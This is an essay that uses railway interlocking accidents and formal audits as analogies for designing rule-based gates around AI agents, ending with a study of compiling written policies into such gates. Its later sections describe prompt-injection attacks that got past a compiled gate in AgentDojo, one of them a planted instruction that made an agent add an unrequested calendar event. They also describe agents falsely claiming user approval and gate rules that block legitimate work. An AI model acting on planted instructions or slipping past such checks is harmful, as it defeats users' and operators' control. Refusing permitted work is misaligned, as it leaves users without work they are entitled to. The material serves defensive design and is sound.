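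Turning off a doubtful safety system has its own risks. At Hockham Road level crossing in Norfolk, Network Rail switched off a computerised warning system because it lacked adequate assurance that the system was safe enough. Vehicle drivers then had to telephone the signaller before crossing. In 2016 a train hit a tractor there and seriously injured its driver, and RAIB identified the reliance on telephone calls as a factor. Network Rail may still have been right not to trust the software, but switching it off brought back the dependence on human communication that the warning system had reduced.

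### Moving the opportunity for error

An interlocking protects against signallers' mistakes, but it relies on designers, installers and testers to do their work correctly. This trade is usually worthwhile because signallers set routes all day under time pressure, while engineers alter the equipment only occasionally and can check one another's work. However, one engineer's mistake can affect every train until someone finds it.

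In most of these accidents, the rules about which routes conflict were sound. At Clapham, a stray wire bypassed a correct rule, and at Waterloo, the wiring supplied a correct rule with false information. At Wingfield, the signal was wrongly connected. Cardiff is less clear, because the designers had left equipment out of the plans for an intermediate stage.

In its list of failures before Clapham, British Rail blamed the collision at East Croydon on a design error in the interlocking and two other failures on contractors' design errors. The Cambrian failure also came from a fault in the software's design, which a restart exposed. A formal audit might find such errors, but it would not by itself have found the wiring fault at Clapham, because that fault was not in the rules.

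RAIB concludes in its summary that following existing procedures would have prevented the events it reviews. This is probably true of the wiring failures, but it offers limited reassurance. Railways adopted interlocking because instructions to signallers were not enough, and instructions to engineers have the same weakness. Equipment that kept a line closed until someone had completed the tests would be better, but this is difficult when the work alters that same equipment.

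Independent checks can help if they use different evidence. A functional test and a wire count catch different mistakes, because the test shows what the circuit does and the count shows what is connected to it. At Waterloo, the drawings, the checking sheets and the wire count all had the same omission, so having another person compare the wires with those drawings would have achieved little.

RAIB's *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield, Derbyshire* (2023) compares the incident with Clapham, Waterloo and Dalwhinnie. The chief inspector, Andrew Hall, notes that in each case work on the wiring had introduced a fault that testing did not detect. He suggests that staff may forget the reasons for the post-Clapham reforms as the accident recedes into the past.

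Forgetting is a plausible explanation but can't be the only one. Staff at Clapham made similar mistakes before those reforms existed, and the tester at Waterloo had previously installed unrecorded wiring on other projects without a known accident. Each time such a shortcut causes no harm, it seems safer than it is. Better memory of Clapham might make staff take the risk more seriously, but a record of every temporary connection would work even if staff had never heard of the accident.

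Stewart (2024) reported for the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail regulator, that three of the five Wingfield recommendations were still open a year after RAIB published them. A recommendation can stay open after work on it has begun. By October 2025, according to ORR (2025), Network Rail had completed a major review of its signal maintenance testing handbook, including the sections on staff competence and planned work. Suppliers and contractors must also meet the new requirements.

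### Successful alterations

Inquiries show that alterations can defeat a good interlocking, but not how often they do. RAIB selected the cases in its summary because the problems had recurred, remained unresolved or could contribute to a fatal accident, and it says the document does not measure risk. Correct relay replacements, and stray wires that testers find before a line reopens, do not lead to published inquiries.

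Four of the British cases since 2016 (Cardiff, Waterloo, Dalwhinnie and Wingfield) followed alterations or maintenance. The inquiries don't say how many comparable jobs staff carried out in that time, so their findings can't show whether the process is poor or is excellent with a few conspicuous failures. Four serious failures would be one in 2,500 if there were 10,000 jobs, or one in 250,000 if there were a million. There may also have been more than four failures, since the circumstances that would expose some faults may never arise.

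A successful first day is weak evidence that an alteration was safe. The Wingfield fault appeared within hours, the Clapham wire became dangerous after two weeks, and the Dalwhinnie derailment came nine months after the replacement. A fault can remain harmless until the traffic changes or someone starts a different job nearby.

Even a thorough inquiry can't always reconstruct what happened. After the Clapham collision, a supervisor cut the bare end off the stray wire on the instructions of his superior, who wanted to make the circuit safe. Investigators therefore couldn't determine whether the end had ever been insulated. They could still establish the main cause, because several people had seen the wire touching the terminal and watched the voltage disappear when they moved it away.

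### A prediction for AI agents

The railway cases suggest that a well-designed gate around an AI agent is most likely to become unsafe when people change its tools, credentials or rules. A developer might replace a tool with one that has broader default permissions, leave an old password active, or add a temporary exception for a test and forget to remove it. If this prediction is right, investigators should be able to trace a large share of forbidden actions to such changes, even if the agent didn't exploit them until months later. The prediction would be wrong if most failures occurred in gates whose tools, credentials and rules hadn't changed since their last full check.

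## Accident inquiries: releases and overrides used in traffic

In some accidents, unlike those at Clapham and Waterloo, a signaller chose to override the interlocking, using a key or button that the railway had supplied for that purpose.

A fail-safe system needs such a release because its faults stop trains, and someone has to get them moving again. But a signaller in the signal box may not be able to tell whether a fault or a train is holding the lock on.

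The Ministry of Transport (1947), reporting on a collision near South Croydon, gave two further reasons for having a release. A signalman may accept a train that then never sets out, and shunting can upset the normal order of operations. The inspecting officer, Lieutenant-Colonel Mount, thought the problem was essentially how to stop signalmen from using the release at the wrong time.

### The Sykes lock-and-block apparatus

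From the late nineteenth century, the Sykes lock-and-block apparatus linked the locks in neighbouring signal boxes to enforce block working, the rule that only one train may be on a section of track at a time.

1. The signalman at A offers the train to B with a bell code. A's starting signal, which admits trains to the section, is locked at danger.
2. If the section is clear, the signalman at B presses a plunger, which unlocks A's starting signal. B's instrument changes to "Train on" and the plunger locks, so he can't press it again.
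3. The signalman at A clears his signal. He can't fully put back its lever until the train has run over a treadle, a contact that the wheels press as they pass. Once he has put the lever back, it stays locked until B presses the plunger again.
4. The train passes B's signals and presses another treadle. The signalman at B puts his signals back to danger behind it, which unlocks his plunger for the next train.

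The apparatus can't detect a train between the treadles. A locked plunger means only that B has accepted a train that has not yet passed the last treadle. The signalman at B can unlock the plunger himself with one turn of a release key, and then nothing in the apparatus keeps a second train out. The regulations therefore required him to make sure first that no train was there. He was also supposed to turn a small hook over the plunger as a reminder while a train was in the section.

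### South Croydon, 1947

On the morning of 24 October 1947, a 29-year-old porter-signalman named Hillier was alone in the box at Purley Oaks, one station south of South Croydon. The fog was so dense that he could no longer see the platforms. He had worked heavy traffic there for about nine weeks and covered two quiet hours a day for another 14 weeks, but he had never worked a signal box in fog. Thirty-eight trains an hour were due to pass on four tracks, so each hour he had to press the plunger 38 times and handle 90 to 100 bell signals, as well as work the levers. Nobody kept a written register of trains at the box.

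At 8.27 a train from Haywards Heath carrying about 800 people entered Hillier's section. He let it into the station, where it stopped at the starting signal because South Croydon Junction, the next box, had given priority to a train from a branch line. It stood there for six or seven minutes with its rear about 190 yards from his box, and he forgot it.

Neary, the signalman at the previous box, had two other trains to send and telephoned to ask how the main line was looking. He kept the question friendly so as not to unsettle Hillier, who was less experienced. Hillier replied "Gor Blimey" and hung up. He saw that his instrument showed "Locked", decided that it had failed, and turned the key. He then signalled to Neary that the section was clear and accepted the next train, from Tattenham Corner.

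Hillier still had two chances to notice his mistake. At about 8.35 South Croydon Junction finally accepted the Haywards Heath train. The bell code was wrong for a train from Tattenham Corner, but Hillier assumed it referred to that train and cleared his signals. The forgotten train then moved off over the treadle, which freed another instrument. Hillier guessed first that track workers had struck the treadle, and then that a rod had slipped. He reset the instrument without putting the signal back to danger.

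The second train, with about 1,000 people on board, ran through the station under clear signals and hit the first at 40 to 45 mph. The collision killed 31 passengers and the driver of the second train.

Hillier had some reason to distrust the equipment, which had failed three times that week while he was on duty. On Monday a treadle failed to free a signal lever, and he had to use the key. In a wrong-side failure on Thursday, the same treadle, now set too finely, freed a lock when no train had passed over it, probably because of vibration from other tracks. On the morning of the accident another treadle failed to free its lever. A third treadle failed three days later, while Mount was inspecting the box.

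All three failures before the accident were on tracks for the opposite direction, so they gave Hillier little reason to suspect the instrument he released. He had also handled that morning's failure correctly by waiting until the next box confirmed that the train had arrived. Mount concluded only that the failures may have influenced Hillier. The inspector who had passed Hillier as competent put more weight on Neary's call, which had suggested that Hillier was delaying traffic.

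The railway had already tried warnings. In July 1946, after another fatal collision caused by misuse of a Sykes key, the Southern Railway's superintendent of operation wrote to all signalmen. A signalman who was offered a train and found his plunger locked had to consult the previous box until he was certain whether the cause was a train, a shunting movement or a fault, "even if this means delay to traffic". If he then used the key, he had to keep his distant signal at caution for the next train. The letter warned that misuse could lead to dismissal, a threat Mount had not seen in any other instruction. Hillier's inspector had also told him to treat the key like a red-hot poker.

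These warnings depended on the signalman checking his own belief, but Hillier was sure that the line was empty. Mount recommended that the signalmen on either side advise in any case of doubt, or that the signalman be required to consult the platform staff before releasing the lock. The second proposal was better at Purley Oaks, because someone on the platform could see the train.

### Battersea Park, Barnes and Crayford

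Ten years earlier, Mount's *Battersea Park 2nd April 1937* had described a collision in which a signalman broke into the apparatus. Childs, a relief signalman, was two hours into his first day in charge of the Battersea Park box. He tried to clear a signal before setting the points, and the signal's control locked. To free it, he and the signalman at the next box had to press buttons at the same time. The other man pressed his, but Childs probably pressed the button next to the right one. When nothing happened, he concluded that the release had failed.

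A special instruction allowed signalmen to break the seal on the instrument case if the releasing apparatus failed. Childs cut the seals and freed the lock by hand. While doing so, or while putting the front of the case back, he probably pressed a different button, which cancelled his acceptance of a train waiting at his home signal, the first signal on the approach to his box. He could do this without anyone else's consent. He then accepted another train, which hit the waiting one and killed ten people. Childs denied most of this account, which Mount reconstructed from tests and demonstrations in the box.

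At Barnes, signalmen also used the release key for routine work. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report on the Collision which occurred on 2nd December 1955 near Barnes* (1956) explains that when a box closed for the night, the signalmen on either side had to press their plungers so that it could leave its signals clear, then reset them with their keys. Putney box closed in this way at about 11.08 p.m. About 15 minutes later, Parish, the signalman at Barnes Junction, was offered a passenger train for Windsor. A goods train he had already accepted was standing out of sight at his home signal, and his instrument correctly showed "Train on".

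The inquiry concluded that Parish had forgotten the goods train. He may have thought that he had not reset the instrument after Putney closed, or that it had failed. He used the key and accepted the Windsor train. The collision and a fire killed 13 people. Parish denied using the key, so the inspecting officer had to infer his reasons.

The same inquiry counted the failures at four neighbouring boxes over 25 months.

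| Failures, November 1953 to November 1955 | Number |
|---|---|
| Signalling equipment other than Sykes | 171 |
| Sykes apparatus and bells, safe side | 61 |
| Sykes apparatus and bells, wrong side | 6 |
| Total | 238 |

In 13 of the 67 Sykes failures the signalman would have needed the key, which is about once every eight months at each box.

Before the collision near Crayford in February 1959, two signalmen agreed on a release while thinking of different trains. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report on the Collision which occurred on 17th February 1959* (1959), Miller, who had 32 years' experience, telephoned Blandford at the next box to say that he had not received a release for his signal. Miller meant the 9.40 from Charing Cross, but Blandford thought he meant the 9.25, which Blandford had accepted about five minutes earlier. Blandford assumed that he had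 not pressed the plunger properly, so he used the key and pressed the plunger again.

The 9.25 was already standing in fog at Blandford's home signal, 55 yards from his box. Miller had forgotten to send the bell signal announcing it, and Blandford didn't open his door to look. The 9.40 ran into it at about 15 mph. Seventeen people went to hospital, but nobody died.

Both men suggested that earlier failures had made them expect another. The inspecting officer rejected this excuse because failures were rare compared with the number of times signalmen used the instruments. That is a fair reason to blame them, but it doesn't show that the failures had no effect. When a plunger was locked, the cause was nearly always a train that the signalman knew about. He thought about using the key only when the lock surprised him. Signalmen seldom forgot a train, so most surprising locks may well have been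 caused by a fault or by an instrument that someone had forgotten to reset. The inquiries don't report what share of surprising locks were false alarms.

### Precautions dropped because of the lock

The driver of the forgotten train at Purley Oaks could have reminded Hillier that the train was there. On British railways, Rule 55 required a crew member of a train held at a signal to go to the signal box. The Ministry of Transport found that the driver was exempt because of the protection lock-and-block gave. He had whistled as he passed the box and then waited.

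The same exemption applied at Barnes and Crayford, where drivers only had to whistle. At Barnes, the inspecting officer tested the goods engine's whistle near the home signal and found it very difficult to hear inside the box with the windows closed. At Crayford, the driver had only "touched" his whistle. After a few minutes, he was preparing to walk to the box anyway when the second train hit his train.

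On lock-and-block lines, railways also usually left out the track circuit at the home signal, which detected a waiting train and prevented the signalman from accepting another. They often installed one on important lines with ordinary block working. Mount said that Battersea Park had no such circuit because it used lock-and-block, and that one would have prevented the accident. The box had also lost the boy who recorded each train in a register, although Mount did not attribute that to trust in the lock.

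Dropping each of these precautions is reasonable if the lock always holds. But a signalman who has forgotten a train is the one most likely to mistake a correct lock for a fault and release it. The driver's visit protected against that lapse of memory, so the exemption removed the visit where it could have helped most. An operator who stops reviewing an AI agent's actions because a gate now checks them takes a similar risk if the agent's user can override the gate.

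### Bad Aibling, 2016

Modern signalling has releases too. According to a Bundestag paper, when a signal in Germany fails, the dispatcher, who does a signaller's job, can move trains by ordering a substitute signal. This extra light lets a train pass the red signal on the dispatcher's authority.

On 9 February 2016 two passenger trains collided head-on on the single track between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor in Bavaria. The official German report, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), records 11 deaths and 27 serious injuries. It attributes the collision to several errors by the dispatcher in using the substitute signal, with incomplete feedback from the interlocking, rules that were hard to apply and inadequate local instructions as contributing factors.

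The dispatcher had already authorised a train from Kolbermoor when he tried to clear the signal for one leaving Bad Aibling. The interlocking correctly prevented this. Pachl (2019) explains in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling* that the dispatcher mistook this for a fault in the block equipment and used the substitute signal without properly checking that the line was clear. When he realised his mistake, he sent an emergency call, but he pressed a button that reached trackside staff instead of the trains.

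The dispatcher had been playing an online game on his phone, and the criminal trial focused on that. Pachl agrees that the game distracted him but argues that it can't fully explain the accident. The control panel had no indicator for the direction in which the single track was reserved. A reserved section stayed dark, and the lamps that showed it was locked lit up for both directions at once. The dispatcher could tell the direction only from a signal that showed clear, and a level crossing delayed one of those signals. Such indicators come with a separate lock on the direction of travel. This line didn't have that lock because its block equipment kept opposing trains apart in another way. In 1984 the railway's head office had called for installations like this one to get the lock, but it set no binding deadline.

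The rule book also didn't explain how dispatchers should find out whether there was a fault. It covered only what to do once they had identified one. Under Swiss rules, when a signal will not clear, the dispatcher must assume that he has left out a step or that traffic is keeping it from clearing, and may suspect a fault only after ruling out both. The German network operator adopted this rule word for word in 2018. Pachl says that the decisive mistakes in two German incidents in 2017 were also made in determining whether there was a fault.

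Hillier and Childs were under pressure from waiting trains. Pachl thinks having too little to do matters more in Germany today, because nearly all recent accidents caused by dispatchers' errors happened at small, quiet places. If he is right, reducing a busy signaller's workload will not by itself prevent misuse of a release.

### Ways to make a release safer

A seal makes a release visible afterwards but doesn't prevent it, as Childs showed with his knife. The Southern Railway replaced the seals at Battersea Park with padlocks that only a skilled lineman could open. It also put split pins through the cancelling buttons so that nobody could press one by accident. The pins were a sensible response to what had probably happened there, but they would not have stopped Hillier, who used his release deliberately.

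Other releases have counters. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung lists a button with a counter for releasing routes. A counter lets a manager compare the number of releases with the reasons staff have written down. It may discourage casual use, but it has little effect on someone who believes the equipment is broken.

Requiring a second person's consent would probably have helped at Battersea Park. Mount called the fact that Childs could cancel the waiting train by himself the "crux" of the case, and recommended that cancelling should need both signal boxes. After the Barnes collision, the inspecting officer thought a similar requirement might have prevented it, but saw many difficulties in applying it everywhere.

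A second person can also consent without checking anything. When Childs asked the next box for a release, the signalman there pressed his button. He did not know why Childs wanted it or what it would do, and did not think it was his job to ask. At Crayford the two men talked, but neither named the train. A second person's consent is useful if that person has separate evidence, such as a view of the platform, and if both people must state which train they mean.

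A compulsory delay gives a forgotten train time to leave or attract attention. Hillier turned the key at about 8.33 or 8.34, and the Haywards Heath train left two or three minutes later. If the key had taken 240 seconds to work, like the approach-locking timer on Australian main signals, his plunger would probably have stayed locked until that train had gone. This would have been partly luck, because the train could have waited longer. The delay would also have applied each time the key was used for a real fault, on a track where a train was due about every four and a half minutes.

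The most reliable design lets the release work only if a detector shows that the track is empty. Unlike a warning or a colleague's consent, this check doesn't depend on what the signalman believes. Point Pleasant Junction, the box that sent the Windsor train towards Barnes, already had it. Its key could not free the plunger while a train stood on the track circuit at the home signal. Barnes Junction had no such circuit. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation was certain that one would have prevented the collision, and the railway agreed to install it. The other three British reports also concluded that track circuits would have prevented their accidents.

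But a track circuit can fail too, usually by showing an empty track as occupied. The key then doesn't work when the signalman needs it. The Sykes regulations had a slower method for when the plunger failed completely. After the signalmen had exchanged the usual bell signals, someone stopped the train, explained the situation to the driver and told him to proceed cautiously. This kept traffic moving without giving the driver a clear signal that might be false.

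On a single-track line, proving that the track is empty may also not be enough. In its comments on the German rules, the Bundesstelle pointed out that the train a dispatcher has to check for may be one he has authorised but that has not yet run. A safe release at Bad Aibling would have required checking for a reservation in the opposite direction as well as for trains.

### The releases that nobody counted

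There is little evidence that these remedies worked. The inspectors' statements about track circuits are expert judgments about what would have happened, but they are convincing because the mechanism is simple and the forgotten trains were standing where a circuit would have detected them. The Barnes report says such circuits had "proved very valuable" on other lines but gives no figures.

Warnings have the worst record. Signalmen misused the key at Purley Oaks 15 months after the 1946 letter, and again in 1955 and 1959, but we can't tell from three accidents whether the letter reduced misuse. Recommendations also took effect slowly. In 1937 Mount asked the Southern Railway to consider stronger safeguards on Sykes releases in the busy suburbs. Ten years later, one man at Purley Oaks could still release the lock by himself. The company had planned to start replacing that signalling with colour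 lights and track circuits in 1940, but the war prevented it.

The most important missing figure is the number of harmless releases. The Barnes inquiry counted the 13 equipment failures that called for the key, but found that no record existed of the "many more occasions" when signalmen used it in ordinary working. Signalmen turned the key about 3,000 times in those 25 months if each of the four boxes used it once a day, or about 430 times if each used it once a week. The risk per use would be about seven times higher under the second guess.

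A good record would also include the times when a signalman used the key wrongly but the train happened to have gone, and the times when a lock stopped him from making a mistake and he did not override it. The Barnes report says that the Sykes locks prevented many more dangerous mistakes than there were accidents with the key. This is plausible, but nobody counted the prevented mistakes either.

### False refusals and AI agents

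Pachl writes that German railways are under pressure to relax their procedures for equipment failures because critics think the precautions cause unnecessary delay. He replies that if procedures meant for rare faults noticeably affect punctuality, the faults are too frequent. By the same reasoning, if users keep having to override a gate around an AI agent, fixing the rules that cause false refusals is safer than making the override easier.

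The railway cases suggest that people who meet many false refusals will learn to override the correct ones too. Suppose a gate stops an agent 100 times, and 95 of the blocked actions were harmless. A user who overrides every refusal will be right 95 times and save time each time, so overriding will seem sensible until one of the other five actions does serious damage. If better rules cut the false refusals to five, only ten refusals would remain, half of them correct, and users would have good reason to read them.

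Hillier handled a real fault correctly on the morning of the accident, so false refusals clearly don't make everyone careless every time. This is a reason to doubt the prediction that users who see more false refusals will override more of the true ones. Developers could test the prediction directly by giving two groups of users the same agent and the same few dangerous requests, but adding many more false refusals for one group.

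## Formal audits: what checking real rule sets turns up

Developers need to find and fix the rules that cause false refusals, preferably before users get into the habit of overriding the gate. Rules that allow too much are harder to notice, because nothing stops working. Software can search a rule set for both kinds of mistake. Railway companies began using such software on interlockings in the 1990s, and researchers have recently started counting the mistakes in rules for AI agents.

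### Proving a rule without listing every state

Iliasov and colleagues developed a program called SafeCap to check Solid State Interlocking, the main computer-based type of interlocking on British main lines. They all run the same core software, but each has its own data file, which contains the rules for its station and works much like a program. The interlocking repeatedly reads the state of the track, points and signals, works out its responses, and sends commands to the equipment. SafeCap checks the rules for the second step.

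A typical data file has about 2,000 yes-or-no variables, which allow about 2²⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 600 digits. SafeCap avoids listing them by proving invariants, which are properties that hold in every state the interlocking can reach. It proves that a property holds when the interlocking starts and that every possible update preserves it. No reachable state can then violate the property, because the first violation would have to come from an update that failed to preserve it.

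One invariant requires the interlocking to have confirmed that every track section over a set of points is clear whenever it commands them to a new position. Suppose an update moves the points to their reverse position when a signaller requests a certain route. The prover assumes that a train is standing on the points and checks whether the update could still send the command. If the update requires the track over the points to be clear, this condition contradicts the assumption and the proof is complete, whatever the values of the other variables. If the programmer left the condition out, the proof fails, and SafeCap shows the engineer the faulty code and the relevant part of the station plan.

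Checking about 50 invariants against 10,000 possible updates requires about 500,000 short proofs. The number of proofs grows in proportion to the size of the system, whereas the number of states grows exponentially. In one project with 190 routes and 112,560 updates, SafeCap checked 55 invariants against every update, about 6.2 million combinations, in 265 seconds on a 16-core computer.

Large stations have been hard to check with programs that explore the states directly. The one used on Namêche, which has only 14 routes, took almost 15 minutes to check 132 invariants. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes how proof by induction, the two-part method above, helped companies check larger stations. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, tried formal verification alongside ordinary testing on line 3bis in 2009 and then adopted it for interlockings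 on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12.

### Safe for a reason that could change

A proof by induction can fail even when the interlocking is safe. Suppose two sets of points always move together and lie in sections 1 and 2 of a route. The interlocking locks both sections when it sets the route, and a passing train frees section 1 before section 2. To save processing time, the programmer had the interlocking check only section 2 before moving the points.

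| Section 1 | Section 2 | Can this happen? | Does the test let the points move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Yes | Yes, safely |
| Locked | Locked | Yes | No |
| Free | Locked | Yes, behind a train | No |
| Locked | Free | No, because section 1 always becomes free first | Yes, dangerously |

The prover has to check the last row unless engineers first rule it out by proving another invariant, that section 2 is never free while section 1 is locked. But the points are then safe only because of the order in which the sections are released. If someone later changed that order, the points could move while section 1 was still locked, even though nobody had changed the rule for moving them.

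### Findings from 26 British interlockings

In about two years, SafeCap checked 26 British interlockings, six as trials and 20 in live projects. Iliasov and colleagues divide the reported violations into errors, vulnerabilities, intentional violations and false positives. They don't say how many fell into each category, so the audit shows what kinds of problem occur in real data but not how common each kind is.

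Errors are mistakes that engineers had to correct. In *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error*, Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues (2019) tested SafeCap on five layouts with 14 known errors, 12 of which they had planted, and it found all 14. According to Newcastle University, where SafeCap began, the two real errors would have let points move under a train, but they were in data versions that were not in service. These trials are a fair test of whether the program works, although its developers chose most of the errors.

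A vulnerability is a violation that can't happen now but could after a later change, like the one in the table. Taylor and colleagues found interlockings that set and cancelled routes at the request of a neighbouring interlocking without making their own checks. This was safe as long as the neighbour made the checks first. An engineer who altered one of the two without understanding the other could remove the only protection. A company would create the same weakness by letting one AI agent act on another's requests without a gate of its own.

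Intentional violations are places where engineers left out a standard protection for operational reasons. In some sidings without passenger trains, the engineers omitted the locking between opposing routes for shunting. At some platforms, they omitted it so that a second train could enter from the opposite end while the first was still there, a form of permissive working. Elsewhere, they left certain points unlocked so that an overlap could swing from one track to another.

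These omissions are direct evidence that pressure for flexibility changes the rules as well as how staff use releases. Each omission has a sensible purpose, but SafeCap reports deliberate omissions and forgotten conditions in the same way, so an experienced signalling engineer has to tell them apart. That is much easier if whoever made the exception wrote down the reason. The audits took place at a single point in each project, so they can't show whether exceptions accumulate over the years.

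False positives are reported violations that don't exist. Iliasov and colleagues say the prover fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the statements it should be able to prove. With 500,000 statements, an engineer could still have up to 50 false alarms to read.

### The price of complicated rules

Many vulnerabilities come from shortcuts that programmers took when processing power was scarce. Taylor and colleagues observe that engineers have used the much greater power of newer computers to add functions, which made the data even more complicated. They recommend testing each condition explicitly, even when another rule seems to guarantee it. They also suggest moving controls with little safety benefit out of the interlocking, because the risk of introducing an error may outweigh that benefit.

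The number of routes is a poor guide to how long an audit takes. The scheme with 190 routes had ten times as many updates as another with 140 routes and took seven times as long to check. Iliasov and colleagues say that the hardest cases often involve several swinging overlaps that depend on one another, so these overlaps add capacity but make the rules harder to understand and check.

### Checking principles instead of accidents

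SafeCap checks 55 signalling principles, which experts derived from the aim of preventing collisions and derailments. Passing these checks does not prove that trains can't collide. Iliasov and colleagues call it "almost hopeless" to verify the absence of such hazards in the strictest sense, partly because safety also depends on drivers and other staff.

This is a reasonable substitute on a railway, where the principles reflect long experience and many accident inquiries. AI agents have no comparable body of tested principles. A company can prove that its gate follows 55 rules, but it has much less reason to believe those rules cover the important dangers.

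Even on railways, the formal check covers only part of what engineers must verify in an interlocking's data, which is itself only part of the signalling, as Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Configurable Interlocking Verification*. Standards also differ between railways and change over time. Iliasov and colleagues therefore propose naming each set of properties, so that engineers know exactly which ones a check included and don't assume that it covered the rest.

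The proof also assumes that installers followed the plans and connected each wire to the function the data assigns to it. A stray wire like the one at Clapham would make that assumption false. At the time of the 26 audits, SafeCap was an additional check, and engineers still tested the data by hand. In *The SafeCap trajectory*, Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2023) report that the railway had formally approved the program and that they had applied it to many commercial projects. They don't say in the summary whether it had replaced any manual tests.

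### When one protection hides a mistake in another

In *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables*, Vanit-Anunchai (2014) used Petri nets to check the control table for Panthong, a double-track station in Thailand. A Petri net is a model in which tokens move between places to represent events, such as a train entering a section. Software can follow every possible sequence of events in the model and look for collisions.

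The table included flank protection, which locks points outside a route so that a train overrunning a signal elsewhere can't run into the route. The stricter rule that Barry described for a double-track junction works the same way. At Panthong, flank protection stopped the interlocking from setting some pairs of routes at once, even though the routes did not overlap.

In one scenario, adding flank protection reduced the number of reachable states from 187,016 to 16. No trains collided in those 16 states, but Vanit-Anunchai found that flank protection was hiding errors in the route-locking part of the table by blocking the combinations of routes in which they would have mattered. He doesn't describe the errors or say how many there were, so this is evidence that flank protection can hide errors, but not that it commonly does.

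His remedy is to check the route locking without flank protection first. To check flank protection, he suggests removing a signal from the model so that trains run past it. Trains should then collide if the protection is absent but not if it is present. The collision matters because it confirms that the protection has an effect.

Developers of AI agents could make the same mistake by testing a gate only in a sandbox with no network. No private data would get out, even if the gate's rule against sending it were wrong. A simulated network that records what the agent sends would reveal the error safely.

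### Turning a written policy into a gate

Companies usually write policies for people, so someone has to translate them into rules before a gate can enforce them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that does most of this translation. It first divides the policy into clauses. A language model then reads the clauses five times, each time proposing rules that use conditions from a fixed list, such as "the user has not confirmed". Ordinary software checks the proposals, repairs or rejects faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the readings produced. The compiler then writes out the rules with the policy sentences they came from.

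People still have to write the list of conditions and the code that tests each one. While the agent works, the gate uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by falsely claiming that the user approved.

Yu and colleagues tried the compiler on the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers.

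| Fault in the proposed rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Required confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Depended on a detail that the tool doesn't use | 8 | 1 |
| Required something that no available tool could do | 5 | 0 |
| Covered every tool and could not be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total faulty | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The retail policy, for instance, required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. In supervisory control terms, the rule was safe but blocking, because the agent could never have done anything.

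After repairs and removing duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, Yu and colleagues found that 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model also proposed faulty rules, so checking is still needed with a better model.

Most of these faults were right-side failures, which would have stopped legitimate work. The compiler also produced wrong-side failures. In AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, it attached a rule about a message's "recipient" to tools without a field of that name. The rule never blocked anything, and 15 of 105 attacks on a workplace messaging system succeeded. An added check found the mismatch and substituted a broader rule, which stopped all 15. But the agent then completed only 14% of ordinary tasks, down from 57%, because many required contacting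 people or opening links that the user had not named.

The software checks each rule separately, so two rules can still block each other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and the gate loaded it without reporting a problem. Wonham and colleagues' warning about separately designed supervisors applies here. Ruling out such conflicts would require checking the whole rule set together.

Other faulty rules are structurally valid but misstate the policy. One telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues checked for such reversals by replaying the rules on records of an agent working without a gate. The faulty rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

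### Comparison with a language model as judge

On τ²-bench, the finished gate reduced the share of the agent's changes to the airline's records that broke the policy from 66% to 3%. In retail the share fell from 31% to 7%. The agent completed slightly more airline tasks and slightly fewer retail tasks with the gate, but neither difference was statistically significant with a single attempt at each task.

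Yu and colleagues also rebuilt a rival design, PolicyGuard, in which a language model reads the conversation and judges each proposed change. Airline conversations took an average of 37.1 seconds with PolicyGuard, compared with 21.3 with the gate. PolicyGuard made 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while the gate made none and took about three millionths of a second per decision. With a strong judge, task success was about the same as with the gate. With a smaller model that a company could run on its own computers, the agent completed 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% with the gate.

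The gate is therefore faster and doesn't depend on the quality of a judge. But Yu and colleagues tested their own company's product against their own reconstruction of a competitor, and have not released the gate's code. A judge can also consider things no fixed rule covers, such as whether a message is misleading.

### Rules that don't match the policy

None of these checks shows that a rule means the same as the sentence it came from. For example, one airline clause reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The rule compiled from it also blocked seat upgrades on those flights, which the policy allowed.

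Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of rules they had written by hand. That set contained the same mistake, so it agreed with all 228 refusals they compared on the airline test, including the wrong ones. The wire count at Waterloo failed in a similar way, because the checking sheets had the same omission as the drawings.

A compiled rule can also be weaker than the policy clause it implements. A travel policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule required only that the user had asked for some change. When a user asked the agent to send an email, an attacker used a planted instruction to make it add a calendar event as well.

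To test their hand-written rules, Yu and colleagues had a commercial language model judge 159 of the agent's actions against the same clauses. They deliberately included many suspected violations. The model disagreed with the rules on 77 actions. The conversation records showed that the model was wrong in 30 of these cases and the rules in three; one remained unresolved.

The other 43 depended on how one interprets the policy. In 24 of them, the question was whether a customer's single "yes" could approve several changes that the agent had announced together. If it could, the agent without a gate broke the airline policy in 37% of its changes instead of 66%. The airline would have to decide which interpretation is right, because no proof can settle that.

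The three cases where the rules were wrong involved a refund to the wrong card and the exchange of an item for itself. Adding two rules to cover them raised the measured violation rate with the retail gate from 3.3% to 6.9%. The agent behaved the same way in both measurements, and the first rate was lower only because the original rules did not cover these actions.

Railway engineers reduce this problem by translating each principle into logic in stages. A signalling engineer first writes the principle in ordinary English, then rewrites it in a fixed form, such as "for every set of points commanded to a new position, it holds that the track is clear". A specialist turns that version into logic, so the engineer can check the wording without knowing any logic. At Namêche, the researchers wrote the properties to be checked from the track plan rather than from the interlocking's data, so that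 a mistake in the data would not reappear in the check.

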